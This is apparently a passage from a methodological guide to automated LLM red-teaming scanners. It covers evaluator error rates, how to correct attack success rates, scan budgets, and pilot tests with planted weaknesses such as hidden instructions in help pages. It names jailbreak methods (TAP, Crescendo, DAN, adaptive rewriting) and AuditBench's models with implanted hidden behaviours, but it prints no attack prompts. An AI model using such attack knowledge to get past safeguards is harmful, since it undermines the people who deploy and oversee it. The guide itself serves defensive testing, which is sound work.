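LLM evaluators made stranger mistakes. In one case, the target's response contained both a refusal and a helpful answer to the same question. The evaluator identified the harmful information but recorded a failed attack because the text contained a refusal. In another, Giskard failed a good refusal because it didn't offer a way to report misuse, which was not a requirement.

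Brokman and colleagues found PyRIT's evaluators the most reliable, but some of the error rates behind that ranking are almost certainly misprints. The paper gives PyRIT's error rate for jailbreaks on Command R as 0.01%. The researchers had labelled 120 of PyRIT's jailbreak answers, and a single mistake among 120 would be 0.8%. If the tiny values are fractions printed as percentages, PyRIT's average error rate rises from about 8% to 12% and Giskard's from about 9% to 11%, which reverses their order.

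The labelled set also left out answers whose outcome was ambiguous, so the evaluators may do worse in a real scan. The comparison tested old versions of the scanners (garak 0.9.0.14.post1, Giskard 2.14.4 and PyRIT 0.2.2.dev0). It is good evidence that scanners made serious mistakes in 2024, but it isn't a sound basis for choosing between today's versions.

Brokman and colleagues also took garak's high success rates as a sign that its attacks were better. But each scanner used its own prompts and evaluator, so a lenient evaluator could also explain garak's high rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about safer systems or stronger attacks come from comparisons like this one, between results that aren't comparable. They work at Microsoft, which makes PyRIT, but their argument applies to every scanner.

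### garak's evaluators in 2026

*When Scanners Lie* (March 2026), a later study also by Fujitsu researchers, tested the evaluators in garak 0.13.2 on 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. The researchers ran each scan three times, with up to 100 prompts per category, and collected about 23,000 prompts and answers.

They then scored every answer twice, once with garak's default evaluators and once with Grok-4.1, an LLM that they gave a general description of a successful attack. About 82% of garak's built-in evaluators use fixed rules. Since both methods scored the same answers, any difference in scores came from the evaluators, not the targets.

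The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six. They disagreed on 97% of the answers in the Misleading category but only 1.3% in Continuation.

To find out which method was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the answers in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. garak's evaluators matched those labels 72% of the time on average, and Grok matched them 89%. The table shows some of the categories.

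| Category | garak's default evaluator | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| DAN | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Antivirus and spam scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| ANSI escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Leak replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |

The default evaluators beat Grok in the last four rows. In three of them, success means printing particular text, such as a terminal control code or a passage from a newspaper, and a rule can check for that directly. In the fourth, TAP, two other LLMs the researchers tried, GPT-4o and Phi-4, both beat the default evaluator, with Phi-4 reaching 94%, so the TAP result looks like a weakness of Grok rather than an advantage of rules.

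Both methods did badly on Topic, which tests whether the target will discuss controversial subjects. The researchers suggest that when every evaluator does badly on a test, its definition of success may be ambiguous. The tester may then need to rewrite or drop the test, because a better evaluator won't fix the ambiguity.

#### Can GPT-5.2 supply the right answers?

All these accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's labels. The study's first author labelled 200 of the same answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. GPT-5.2 counted ten attacks as successful that he considered failed, and missed four that he considered successful.

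These mistakes probably don't change the overall result. If GPT-5.2 is wrong 7% of the time, then Grok, which disagrees with it 11% of the time, must be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time, so its true accuracy is between 82% and 96%. By the same reasoning, the default evaluators' accuracy is between 65% and 79%, so Grok would still be more accurate.

The results for single categories are much less certain, because 200 samples across 25 categories is an average of eight each. Three of GPT-5.2's false alarms were in ANSI escape, so the 0.3-point difference there is not meaningful. In the test for invented packages, GPT-5.2 had only the goal, the prompt and the answer, with no list of real packages to check. Grok matched GPT-5.2's labels 96.3% of the time and garak's package lookup matched them 90.3% of the time, but Grok's higher figure may only show that the two LLMs recognise the same package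 names.

GPT-5.2 may also have used a looser definition of success than garak. Its instructions were to count any answer that "satisfies, advances, or meaningfully complies with" the goal. A partial success could meet that definition but fail a garak rule that requires an exact string, without either judgment being wrong. This kind of mismatch may partly explain the extreme result for Misleading.

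### Replacing only the worst evaluators

A tester can improve verdicts without sending every answer to an LLM. *When Scanners Lie* replaced garak's evaluators with Grok one category at a time, starting with the categories where accuracy would improve most.

| Evaluators replaced | Accuracy | Extra cost per scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | $0 |
| The first few | 81.9% | $0.15 |
| The next group as well | 88.6% | $1.66 |
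| 17 | 89.9% | not stated |
| All | 89.3% | $5.25 |

The original scan cost between $14 and $15, so replacing every evaluator would add more than a third to the cost and give slightly worse results than replacing 17. Latent Injection was the most expensive category, with long prompts that accounted for 47% of the input tokens, but Grok improved accuracy there by only two points. These prices apply to Grok-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure service, but long prompts will be expensive to judge with any model priced by the token.

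The categories in which an LLM should replace garak's evaluator may differ for another target or another version of garak. To find them, a tester can run both evaluators on about 100 answers per category and read 20 of the disagreements. If the LLM is usually right, it should judge that category. It also helps to read a few answers on which the evaluators agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

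Taking a majority vote among several LLMs didn't improve accuracy in this study. A vote among Grok, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was 88.1% accurate, slightly worse than Grok alone.

### Evidence from outside Fujitsu

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal report much worse results for LLM judges. They used five attack methods on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. They then tested four judges that other researchers had trained or designed for safety work, including Llama Guard 3, on a set in which half the answers were harmful. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

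This contradicts Grok's 89% less directly than it seems to. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to score and make up much of an ordinary scan. They also tested specialised judges, not a large general model like Grok. The study provides little evidence about missed attacks, because any attack that StrongREJECT missed never reached the human labellers.

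The paper is more informative about false alarms. People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The labellers also defined "harmful" fairly broadly, counting an answer if the model was trying to comply, even when its instructions wouldn't have worked.

Attacks that make many attempts are especially prone to false alarms. Best-of-N, for example, tries small variations of a prompt (up to 10,000 in this study) and keeps the most harmful-looking answer. In one comparison, it had the highest reported attack success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

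The same problem affects any figure that counts a prompt as successful if any try succeeds, including garak's hit@k. Suppose no attack succeeds and the evaluator's specificity is 95%. If its false alarms are independent, it will wrongly flag 23% of prompts at least once in five tries, and 64% in 20 tries. In practice, false alarms tend to recur on the same prompts, so the increase would probably be slower. Still, if a prompt has only one hit in 20 tries, someone should read that hit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

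The researchers agree with the Fujitsu team about voting. For some kinds of request, nearly all the judges agreed, and they were consistently wrong. When all the other judges misread an answer, the remaining one usually did too.

### garak's scores for its own detectors

Testers can look up how some of garak's detectors perform. garak tests them on answers labelled by people or groups of LLMs, and ranks them by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (another name for sensitivity).

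$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

garak calls a score above 0.8 excellent and a score of 0.2 or below critical. For detectors with at least 50 labelled answers, it also gives a confidence interval. It draws 10,000 random samples from the labelled answers, with replacement, and calculates F1 for each.

An excellent detector can do badly on a well-defended target, because precision falls when real successes are rare, as with the skill scanners. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.90 if half the labelled answers are real successes. If only 5% are, its precision falls to 32% and its F1 to 0.47, which garak would classify as moderate.

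Sensitivity and specificity are better for predicting how a detector will do in a new scan. Garak's metrics file lists sensitivity as "hit_recall" and specificity as "pass_recall".

The confidence intervals in garak's reports account for a detector's mistakes only when garak has sensitivity and specificity scores for that detector, and some detectors have none. Without those scores, garak treats the detector as perfect and the interval covers only sampling error, so even a narrow interval may be far from the true value.

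### Correcting the success rate

A tester who knows an evaluator's sensitivity and specificity can use a formula to correct the reported success rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM evaluators.

Let p be the true success rate, r the rate the scanner reports, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The scanner's hits include the real successes it catches, Se·p, and the failed attacks it flags by mistake, (1 − Sp)(1 − p):

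$$r = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this by collecting the terms that contain p:

$$r = (Se + Sp - 1)\,p + (1 - Sp)$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a scanner reports a success rate of 20%. Its sensitivity is 63%, as in the worst case from the 2024 comparison, and its specificity is 95%, a value chosen for this example. Then

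$$p = \frac{0.20 + 0.95 - 1}{0.63 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.15}{0.58} \approx 0.26$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 259 would be real successes. The scanner would catch 163 and miss 96. It would also wrongly flag 37 of the other 741, so it would report 200 successes, or 20% of the answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the precision. Here the precision is 163/200, or about 82%, so the corrected rate would be 16%. This correction removes the false alarms but does not account for the 96 successes the scanner missed. It is reasonable for checking whether an attack works as well as its inventor claims, but it can understate the danger to a company testing its own product.

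#### When the correction fails

The formula works only if the evaluator is better than random guessing, meaning that Se + Sp is greater than 1, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). If the sum is only slightly above 1, the denominator is tiny, and the result becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With the evaluator above, a one-point change in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 1.7 points. If sensitivity and specificity were each 55%, the same change would move it by 10 points.

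The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If the tester measured the 95% specificity on 100 failed attacks, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from 17% to 29%, even if every other number were exact.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, shows one way to include all this uncertainty. Adapted to a scan, the method draws a random set of prompts from the results, along with plausible values for the sensitivity and specificity, and applies the formula. After 10,000 rounds of this, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. The method draws whole prompts rather than individual answers because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

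The formula also assumes that the evaluator performs the same on the new scan as on the answers used to measure it, which is the hardest assumption to defend. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy on direct requests ranged from 45% for answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for those from Gemma 27B. A corrected rate below zero is a clear warning that the assumption may not hold. For example, if the evaluator above reported only 3%, the formula would give about −3%, which suggests that its specificity on this target is higher than 95%.

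A comparison between two models can also be misleading if the evaluator is less accurate on one of them. Suppose attacks succeed on both models 20% of the time, and the evaluator's specificity is 95% for both. If its sensitivity is 63% for the first model and 90% for the second, perhaps because the first writes in a less familiar style, the reported rates will be about 17% and 22%. The first model would look safer only because the evaluator misses more of its failures.

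Checking the scan itself is often simpler. The tester takes a random sample of the flagged answers and another of the passed answers, and has someone read both without seeing the verdicts. In the 1,000-answer example, about 82% of the flagged answers would be real successes, along with 12% of the passed ones. The estimated success rate is then 0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 0.12, or 26% again. This takes more reading, but it doesn't assume that the evaluator's error rates are the same as on an earlier target.

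### What a clean scan shows

Suppose a scanner flags none of a target's 300 answers. With a perfect evaluator and independent attempts, the true success rate for those attacks could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the evaluator detects only 63% of successes, the limit rises to 1.6%, and if it detects only 20%, to 5%. If it can't recognise a success at all, for example because it searches for a marker that the model never prints, a clean scan provides no information about the target.

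The tester can check whether the evaluator misses successful attacks by giving it 20 or 30 answers from attacks known to have succeeded, preferably in the target's own style. If the evaluator misses many of them, the tester should replace it before looking at the scan's results.

Someone should also read a sample of the answers that passed. garak's *analyze* documentation describes a script that picks ten positive and ten negative examples from probes with many failures, so for a clean scan the tester has to draw the sample from the full record. If a person reads 60 passed answers and finds no successful attacks that the scanner missed, then at 95% confidence, up to about 5% of all the passed answers could still be successful attacks.

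Even if a scanner judges every response correctly, its result applies directly only to the prompts it used. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Estimates of the wider accuracy have larger margins of error because they also account for which questions happened to be chosen. Security testing has a further difficulty because attackers choose prompts they expect to work, which may not resemble a random sample.

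A static scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts. In multimodal tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks that kept rewriting failed prompts succeeded far more often than direct requests. Some of that gap could be false alarms, since each new try gives the evaluator another chance to mistake a failed attack for a successful one. But a tester who had run only the direct requests would have had little warning that rewritten prompts might succeed.

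A useful report of a clean scan might state that garak 0.17.1 flagged none of the target's 300 answers to 60 static jailbreak prompts, and that the evaluator recognised 27 of 30 known successful jailbreaks. It might also state that a person checked 60 of the answers and found no successful jailbreaks that the evaluator had missed, and that nobody tried an adaptive attack.

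## How much scanning do time, money and compute allow?

A service that accepts 60 requests a minute could return the 300 answers in that last example in five minutes. A default garak run, with 80,000 requests or more, would take at least 22 hours at the same rate. Most testers have the time and money for a scan between these two sizes, and they can estimate how long it will take and what it will cost before they start.

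### Counting the calls

The number of calls to the target is roughly

$$N = \text{probes} \times \text{prompts per probe} \times \text{repeats} \times \text{turns} \times \text{variants}$$

Variants are versions of the same prompt, such as translations or encodings. A plain scan uses one variant of each prompt and one turn. For example, 40 probes with 256 prompts each, and every prompt sent 5 times, make 51,200 calls, which take about 14 hours at 60 calls a minute. Adding two paraphrases of every prompt would triple the time to about 43 hours.

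The 256 is garak's default soft cap on prompts per probe. Some probes exceed it and others have only a handful of prompts, so the estimate can be too low or too high.

The default number of repeats is less certain. garak's configuration reference lists 5 and NVIDIA's package page lists 10, but the maintainers' advice on faster runs also uses 5, so 5 is the best guess. The listed settings for a single probe can show 1, but the setting for the whole run often overrides it. garak also reads a site configuration file if the machine has one, which could change the number without the tester noticing. The 14-hour scan would take 28 hours with 10 repeats instead of 5. Testers can easily check the number by running one small probe and dividing the number of answers by the number of prompts.

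Some services can return several answers to one request. The 51,200 answers would then take 10,240 requests, which helps if the service limits requests per minute. With other services, garak has to send the prompt again for each answer.

The evaluator and attacker may also need model calls. Here, an LLM judge would double the total to at least 102,400. In an adaptive attack with a judge checking every reply, 100 conversations of ten turns take 1,000 calls to each of the three models (target, attacker and judge). If the attack stops as soon as it succeeds, those figures are maximums, and a well-defended target takes longer to scan than a weak one. A trial run on a weak model can therefore lead you to underestimate the budget you need.

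### From calls to hours

If the scanner sends one request at a time and the target takes five seconds to answer, it gets 12 answers a minute, and 51,200 calls take three days. garak's maintainers warn that such runs often take days and sometimes weeks. Sending requests in parallel helps until the scan reaches the service's rate limit:

$$\text{calls per minute} = \min\left(\text{rate limit},\ \frac{60 \times \text{parallel requests}}{\text{seconds per answer}}\right)$$

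The maintainers recommend 32 parallel requests for a hosted target. At five seconds per answer, that would at best give 384 calls a minute and finish the scan in just over two hours. But if the rate limit is 60 calls a minute, five parallel requests are enough to reach it, and the other 27 mostly produce errors and retries. NVIDIA's tutorial for its own garak service also uses 32 parallel requests, but runs only two probes to make hitting a rate limit less likely.

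These are the garak settings that most affect the length of a scan:

| Setting | Default | What changing it does |
|---|---|---|
| generations | 5 | Fewer repeats shorten the scan but can miss occasional failures |
| soft_probe_prompt_cap | 256 | A lower cap shortens many large probes and makes their results less accurate |
| parallel_attempts | Off | Sends different prompts at the same time |
| parallel_requests | Off | Sends copies of one prompt at the same time, which is usually slower than the setting above |
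| extended_detectors | Off | Runs more detectors on each answer, which is slower but more thorough |

garak finishes one probe before it starts the next, so a probe with ten prompts can't make use of 32 parallel attempts. A tester can get around this by running each probe as a separate job and merging the reports with garak's aggregation tool. Separate jobs also limit the damage from a crash and make it easy to run the most important probes first. (If someone stops an ordinary run halfway, the later probes have no results at all.) Jobs that use the same account will usually share its rate limit, though.

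### From calls to money

Providers usually charge one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens, both quoted per million:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N \times (\text{input tokens} \times \text{input price} + \text{output tokens} \times \text{output price})}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Suppose the average prompt has 200 tokens, the average answer has 300, and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The 51,200 calls would cost about $10 for input and $77 for output, or about $87. These prices are invented, and real ones change often, so the tester should use the provider's current price list.

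Answer length affects the cost most. A reasoning model that averages 3,000 output tokens per answer would raise the bill to about $780. The garak scan in *When Scanners Lie* cost about $15 because it used at most 100 prompts from each category and cut answers off at 512 tokens.

An LLM judge reads the prompt, the answer and its own instructions. If these total 700 tokens and the judge replies with a single word, judging adds about $36 at the same prices. If the judge also writes a 200-token explanation, the added cost rises to about $87, which doubles the cost of the scan. Explanations help the people who check the verdicts, so requesting them only for the answers the judge flags is a sensible compromise.

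A long conversation costs more than the same number of separate prompts, because each call usually includes everything said so far. With 200-token messages and 300-token replies, a ten-turn conversation uses 24,500 input tokens, while ten separate prompts use 2,000. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the difference in cost.

For many teams, the largest expense will be staff time. If the scanner flags 5% of 51,200 answers, someone has to read 2,560 of them. At a minute each, checking this $87 scan takes about 43 hours. Reading a random sample of 100 flagged answers takes less than two hours and is usually enough to show whether the evaluator can be trusted.

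### Hosted and local targets

A model on the tester's own hardware has no charge per token, but the graphics card limits which models can run and how fast. The memory needed for the weights is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. At two bytes each, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB and one with 70 billion needs 140 GB, more than most single cards have. Storing the larger model at half a byte per parameter reduces that to 35 GB, but the tester is then scanning a quantised model, which may not refuse the same requests as the original. Each conversation in progress also uses memory, and longer prompts use more, so fewer conversations can run in parallel.

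Scan time depends on how many tokens per second the machine can generate. The scan above needs about 15.4 million output tokens. At 50 tokens per second, that takes 85 hours. If the machine can process many prompts at once and reach 1,000 tokens per second in total, the scan takes just over four hours. On a server rented at $3 an hour, the slow scan would cost about $256 and the fast one about $13. A rented server can therefore be much cheaper or much more expensive than a hosted model, depending on how busy the tester keeps it.

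garak's maintainers strongly recommend a remote connection to anyone in a hurry. When garak loads a model itself, it can usually run only one copy and send one prompt at a time, and such runs are more likely to fail partway through. Testers can avoid much of this on their own hardware by running the model in serving software such as vLLM and connecting garak to that as if it were a remote service.

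TrustyAI's *Out-Of-Tree Llama Stack provider for Garak Red-teaming* estimates how long garak takes to scan Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, served with vLLM. Three probes take about 5 minutes, five categories of attack take about an hour, and the probes for OWASP's Top 10 take about 8 hours. A team could run the 5-minute scan on every code change and the 8-hour one overnight. Scans would take longer with a larger model or a slower GPU.

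The attacker and judge also need memory if they run locally. In a static scan, the tester can save all the target's answers, unload the target and then load the judge. This doesn't work for an adaptive attack, because the attacker has to read each reply before it writes the next message. A GPU with enough memory for a static scan may have too little for an adaptive one.

### Licence quotas

Free tools can also have usage limits. Promptfoo's free edition includes 10,000 red-team probes a month, according to the company's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. Here, a probe is a single request to the target, not a packaged test as in garak. Every turn of a conversation counts, according to Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits*. Running 200 ten-turn conversations five times each would therefore use a full month's allowance, and the 51,200-call scan would use more than five months' worth.

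Once a team passes the limit, Promptfoo blocks new red-team scans until the first of the next month. A team that exceeds the limit with a broad survey on the 3rd could then have no security checks on its releases for four weeks. A built-in command shows how much a team has used, and the team should reserve enough for its regular checks before starting a large scan.

Promptfoo attributes the limit to the cost of running the models that generate and grade some tests. Its paid editions have custom limits and prices, so a buyer needs to estimate the number of calls before asking for a quote.

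### What a small sample can show

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tries without a success | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
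| 1,000 | 0.3% |

From about 30 tries onwards, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of tries, so halving it takes twice as many tries. Halving the margin of error around a success rate takes four times as many. If about 10% of attacks succeed, the margin is roughly 6 percentage points either way after 100 tries and 3 after 400.

The formula treats the tries as independent, but repeats of one prompt aren't. Suppose a scan sends 20 prompts five times each and all 100 answers are clean. It would be tempting to claim a limit of 3%, but a target that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. Survey statisticians use a standard correction for grouped data like this, which gives the number of independent tries the sample is worth:

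$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (r - 1)\rho}$$

Here r is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With a correlation of 0.8, the 100 answers give about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the limit rises to 12%. A scan that finds no failures gives no way to estimate the correlation, so it is safer to count prompts instead of answers, which gives a limit of 14% for 20 prompts.

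Even that may be too optimistic if the prompts are 20 versions of one template. Repeating a single jailbreak 100 times can show that it rarely works, but provides almost no evidence about jailbreaks in general.

Sending 100 different prompts once each gives a better estimate of how often a class of attack succeeds than sending 20 prompts five times each. Repeats are more useful for checking whether a particular attack ever works, as in a regression check. garak's maintainers recommend at least two repeats because a single one can miss occasional behaviour.

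A tester who needs to save calls can cut the repeats for large probes and keep them for small ones. If a probe has 256 prompts and each has a 20% chance of success, a single pass would produce about 51 hits. With only three such prompts, a single pass would find nothing about half the time.

### An adaptive scan in three hours

Dreadnode, a company that makes AI red-teaming software, claims that its tool can reduce weeks of work to hours. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes instructions in plain language, picks the attacks, runs them and writes the report. In a test on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 harmful or discriminatory goals, the agent ran 674 attacks, which took 7,727 trials and about three hours. The reported success rate was 85%.

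That rate is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The study lists 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, so only 62% of the attacks worked even if partial successes are included. The 85% corresponds to 573 "findings", 152 more than the jailbreaks and partial successes combined. Exactly 152 findings had low severity, so the 85% seems to count 152 refusals as successes. The jailbreak rate of 59.5% is a better summary, though it still depends on an automated judge. That judge, Kimi K2, also wrote the attacks and may have judged too many of them successful.

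The claim about speed is more believable, but the study doesn't test it properly. All three authors work for Dreadnode, and they didn't time an expert doing the same job with another tool. An expert with a finished PyRIT script might also need only a few hours of machine time, so the agent's main advantage is probably that nobody has to write the script. Dheekonda and colleagues also acknowledge that they used a limited set of attacks and goals, and that a comprehensive assessment takes days.

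Llama Scout was also an easy target. In the study, 80% of the undisguised attacks succeeded. A more resistant model would require more trials.

The trial counts are still useful for planning. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needed an average of 25.4 trials per goal, compared with 9.4 for Crescendo and 8.6 for the related Graph of Attacks with Pruning. TAP's reported success rate was also slightly lower, at 96% against 100% for the other two. On this target, a tester with little time would have done better to start with Crescendo than with TAP. The order could be different on another model, so it makes sense to try each method on five or ten goals before committing the whole budget to one.

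### What to cut first

The best things to cut are tests whose results wouldn't change any decision. After that, every cut loses something.

| Cut | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Attack classes that don't apply to the application | Nothing, unless the tester has misjudged what the application can do |
| Near-duplicate variants | Gaps in a filter that blocks one encoding but not another |
| LLM judges where a fixed rule works | Successes that the rule doesn't recognise |
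| Repeats, from five to two | Failures that happen only occasionally |
| Prompts per probe | Precision, and some unusual prompts that might have worked |

Suppose 8 of the 40 probes test generated code, which the chatbot never writes, and another 12 are near-duplicates. Dropping them leaves 20 probes and 25,600 calls. Cutting the repeats to two reduces that to 10,240 calls. At 60 calls a minute, the scan then takes less than three hours instead of 14, and costs about $17 instead of $87. However, with only two repeats, probes with 6 to 14 prompts would lose their confidence intervals, because garak needs 30 answers to calculate one.

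Lowering the prompt cap to 100, as TrustyAI does in its example of a faster scan, would reduce the total to 4,000 calls, and the scan would take just over an hour. For a probe with 256 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result would rise from about 1.2% to 3%, counting each prompt once. That is acceptable for a first survey but may not be for an audit.

garak also has a ready-made "fast" configuration with a selection of light probes. It is convenient for a quick look, but the tester should check which probes it leaves out, because the attack they are most worried about could be one of them.

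Replacing a judge with a fixed rule takes more care, because it could make the results of an open-ended jailbreak test worthless. It is usually better to judge a random sample of those answers well than to judge all of them badly.

A scanner can also save calls by starting with the attacks that need the fewest. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a garak feature that does this, which the company still labels a preview. The scan begins with plain harmful requests, then adds hostile system prompts, then translates the requests, and finally uses TAP. Each method runs only on the prompts for which all earlier methods failed.

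With Red Hat's defaults of 30 prompts for each of eight harm categories, the scan would start with 240 prompts. If the cheaper methods succeed on 180 of them, TAP would only need to run on the other 60. At 25 calls per prompt, it would make 1,500 calls to the target instead of 6,000.

This approach works well for finding which requests can get through by any route, but poorly for comparing attack methods, because TAP gets only the hardest prompts. A mistake by the judge can also do more damage than usual, because a prompt whose refusal is wrongly counted as a success in the first round never reaches the stronger attacks. Someone should read a sample of the early successes before the expensive attacks begin.

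## How can the criteria be combined into a choice?

Some criteria can rule a scanner out, while others only make it more or less attractive. Starting with the first kind saves time, since there is no point in comparing the running costs of a scanner that can't reach the target.

1. Write the feared outcome as an event that a test can detect.
2. Discard any tool that can't reach the target or observe the event.
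3. Discard any tool that would break the rules on data or the test environment.
4. Run a small pilot with the tools that remain.
5. Compare the useful findings they produce per hour and per dollar.

### From a fear to a shortlist

"The chatbot might leak customer data" is too vague to test. A testable version is "A user logged in as customer A gets a reply containing the order number planted in customer B's account." This specifies where the attacker starts, what has to happen and where the evidence appears. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 attacks by AI models on a server with three planted weaknesses, defines success just as concretely. For one weakness, success required a directory listing that included a file called credentials.txt.

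The event a team fears often rules out tools that seemed suitable. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that PyRIT can score an agent's claim that it will disable a firewall, but doesn't natively check whether the agent did so. If the team fears the actual change to the firewall, PyRIT is unsuitable unless someone can connect it to the agent's tool log in the time available.

Rules on data and the environment may exclude only one way of running a tool. Agent Security Index repeats a warning from the makers of AI-Infra-Guard that the tool's web platform has no authentication and should not be exposed to the public internet. A company could still run it on an internal machine that only the testers can reach.

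If no tool meets the criteria, the team can ask the developers for a test endpoint or have people run the test by hand. Rewriting the event to suit an available tool would leave the original event untested.

### Why published results can't replace a pilot

Two studies tested Cisco's Skill Scanner on malicious agent skills. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it detected 73 of 80, or 91%. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), it detected 2.5%. The studies used different skills and may have used different settings. A company that read only one of them could badly misjudge how well the scanner would work for it.

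A pilot is a small test of the scanners. The tester plants known weaknesses in a copy of the target and counts how many each scanner finds. The tester can then calculate what share of them each scanner missed, which isn't possible in an ordinary scan because nobody knows how many weaknesses there are to find.

### How NIST tested scanners with planted bugs

The most detailed precedent comes from scanners that read source code. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) describe a NIST exercise in *SATE VI Report* that used an old version of Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. They collected 49 real bugs from its history and planted 26 more. For almost all 75, they had an input that triggered the bug, which proved that it existed.

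Three of the 11 scanners found none of the bugs, and the other eight found between 11% and 23%. The researchers also ran the scanners on a version with the bugs fixed. They then calculated a discrimination rate, which counts a bug only if the scanner flags the faulty code and not the repaired code. One scanner, which the report calls Tool D, found 13 bugs but also flagged the repaired version of six of them, so its score fell from 17% to 9%.

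The planted bugs were too easy. Scanners that found any bugs found an average of 29% of the planted ones and 9% of the real ones. A test with only planted bugs would have ranked Tool F first, because it found the most (42%), but it found only one of the 49 real bugs. Tool C found the most real bugs (18%) and 31% of the planted ones.

Delaitre and colleagues warn readers not to choose tools based on these results, and advise them to test tools on their own code. The method is still useful for LLM scanners. A pilot should include weaknesses found in the real application or in similar ones, and some that are hard to find.

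*AuditBench* (2026) is one precedent for language models. It offers 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours for comparing auditing tools. Some tools that did well on their own did not improve an AI agent's results when it used them to investigate the models. Human testers could have similar trouble, so the people who will use a scanner should run the pilot.

Orq's *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks* is closer to a test of prompt scanners. Orq compared Promptfoo, DeepTeam and its own tool, Evaluatorq, on a deliberately vulnerable agent, a hardened one and a bare model. A panel of three outside LLMs then judged every attack. DeepTeam ranked first according to its own judge but last according to the panel.

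Promptfoo's "goat" attack worked best on the vulnerable agent, succeeding 80% of the time, but it succeeded only 5% of the time on the hardened agent. A pilot on a very weak copy could therefore favour attacks that fail against real defences. Evaluatorq had the highest success rates, but Orq has a stake in that result and says there was no clear winner. The evidence for using one judge for all the tools doesn't depend on which tool won.

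### Running the pilot

A team can practise on an existing vulnerable application, as NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) does with Promptfoo. A copy of the team's own application is better for choosing a scanner. In a support chatbot, the tester might plant a marker in the system prompt, let one test customer look up another's orders, and hide an instruction in a help page. About a dozen such weaknesses would be enough for a small pilot.

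Someone should first confirm by hand that each planted weakness works, because a scanner shouldn't be marked down for missing one that doesn't. The weaknesses also need to be independent. In Wireshark, one bug could stop the program before it reached another, so Delaitre and colleagues checked for this after planting each bug. In a chatbot, a single message that prints the whole system prompt would reveal every marker in it, so a scanner that found one leak would be credited with all three planted leaks. The tester can avoid this by planting each weakness in a separate copy of the chatbot.

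Each weakness also needs a harmless control. The best control is usually the same copy with that weakness repaired, as in the NIST exercise. If a scanner flags both versions, it hasn't recognised the weakness.

Planted markers make many verdicts easy to check and sharply improve precision, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026). For the remaining tests, a person should label perhaps 30 flagged answers and 30 passed ones for each scanner, without seeing the scanner's verdicts. Changing only the evaluator can move a reported vulnerability score by up to 33% in either direction, according to *When Scanners Lie*.

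The tester should also check how many attacks reached the target. In Orq's comparison, a content filter on the attacking model blocked many of DeepTeam's attacks before they were sent. Orq also suspects that GPT-5 Mini looked unusually robust because the attacking model was closely related to it and had similar safety training. Using an attacking model from a different family avoids this.

Finally, the tester should repeat the whole run, ideally three times. A scanner that finds the same eight weaknesses every time suits a release check better than one that finds a different eight each time, although the second might find more over several runs.

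### Calculating the results

The pilot gives two rates for each scanner:

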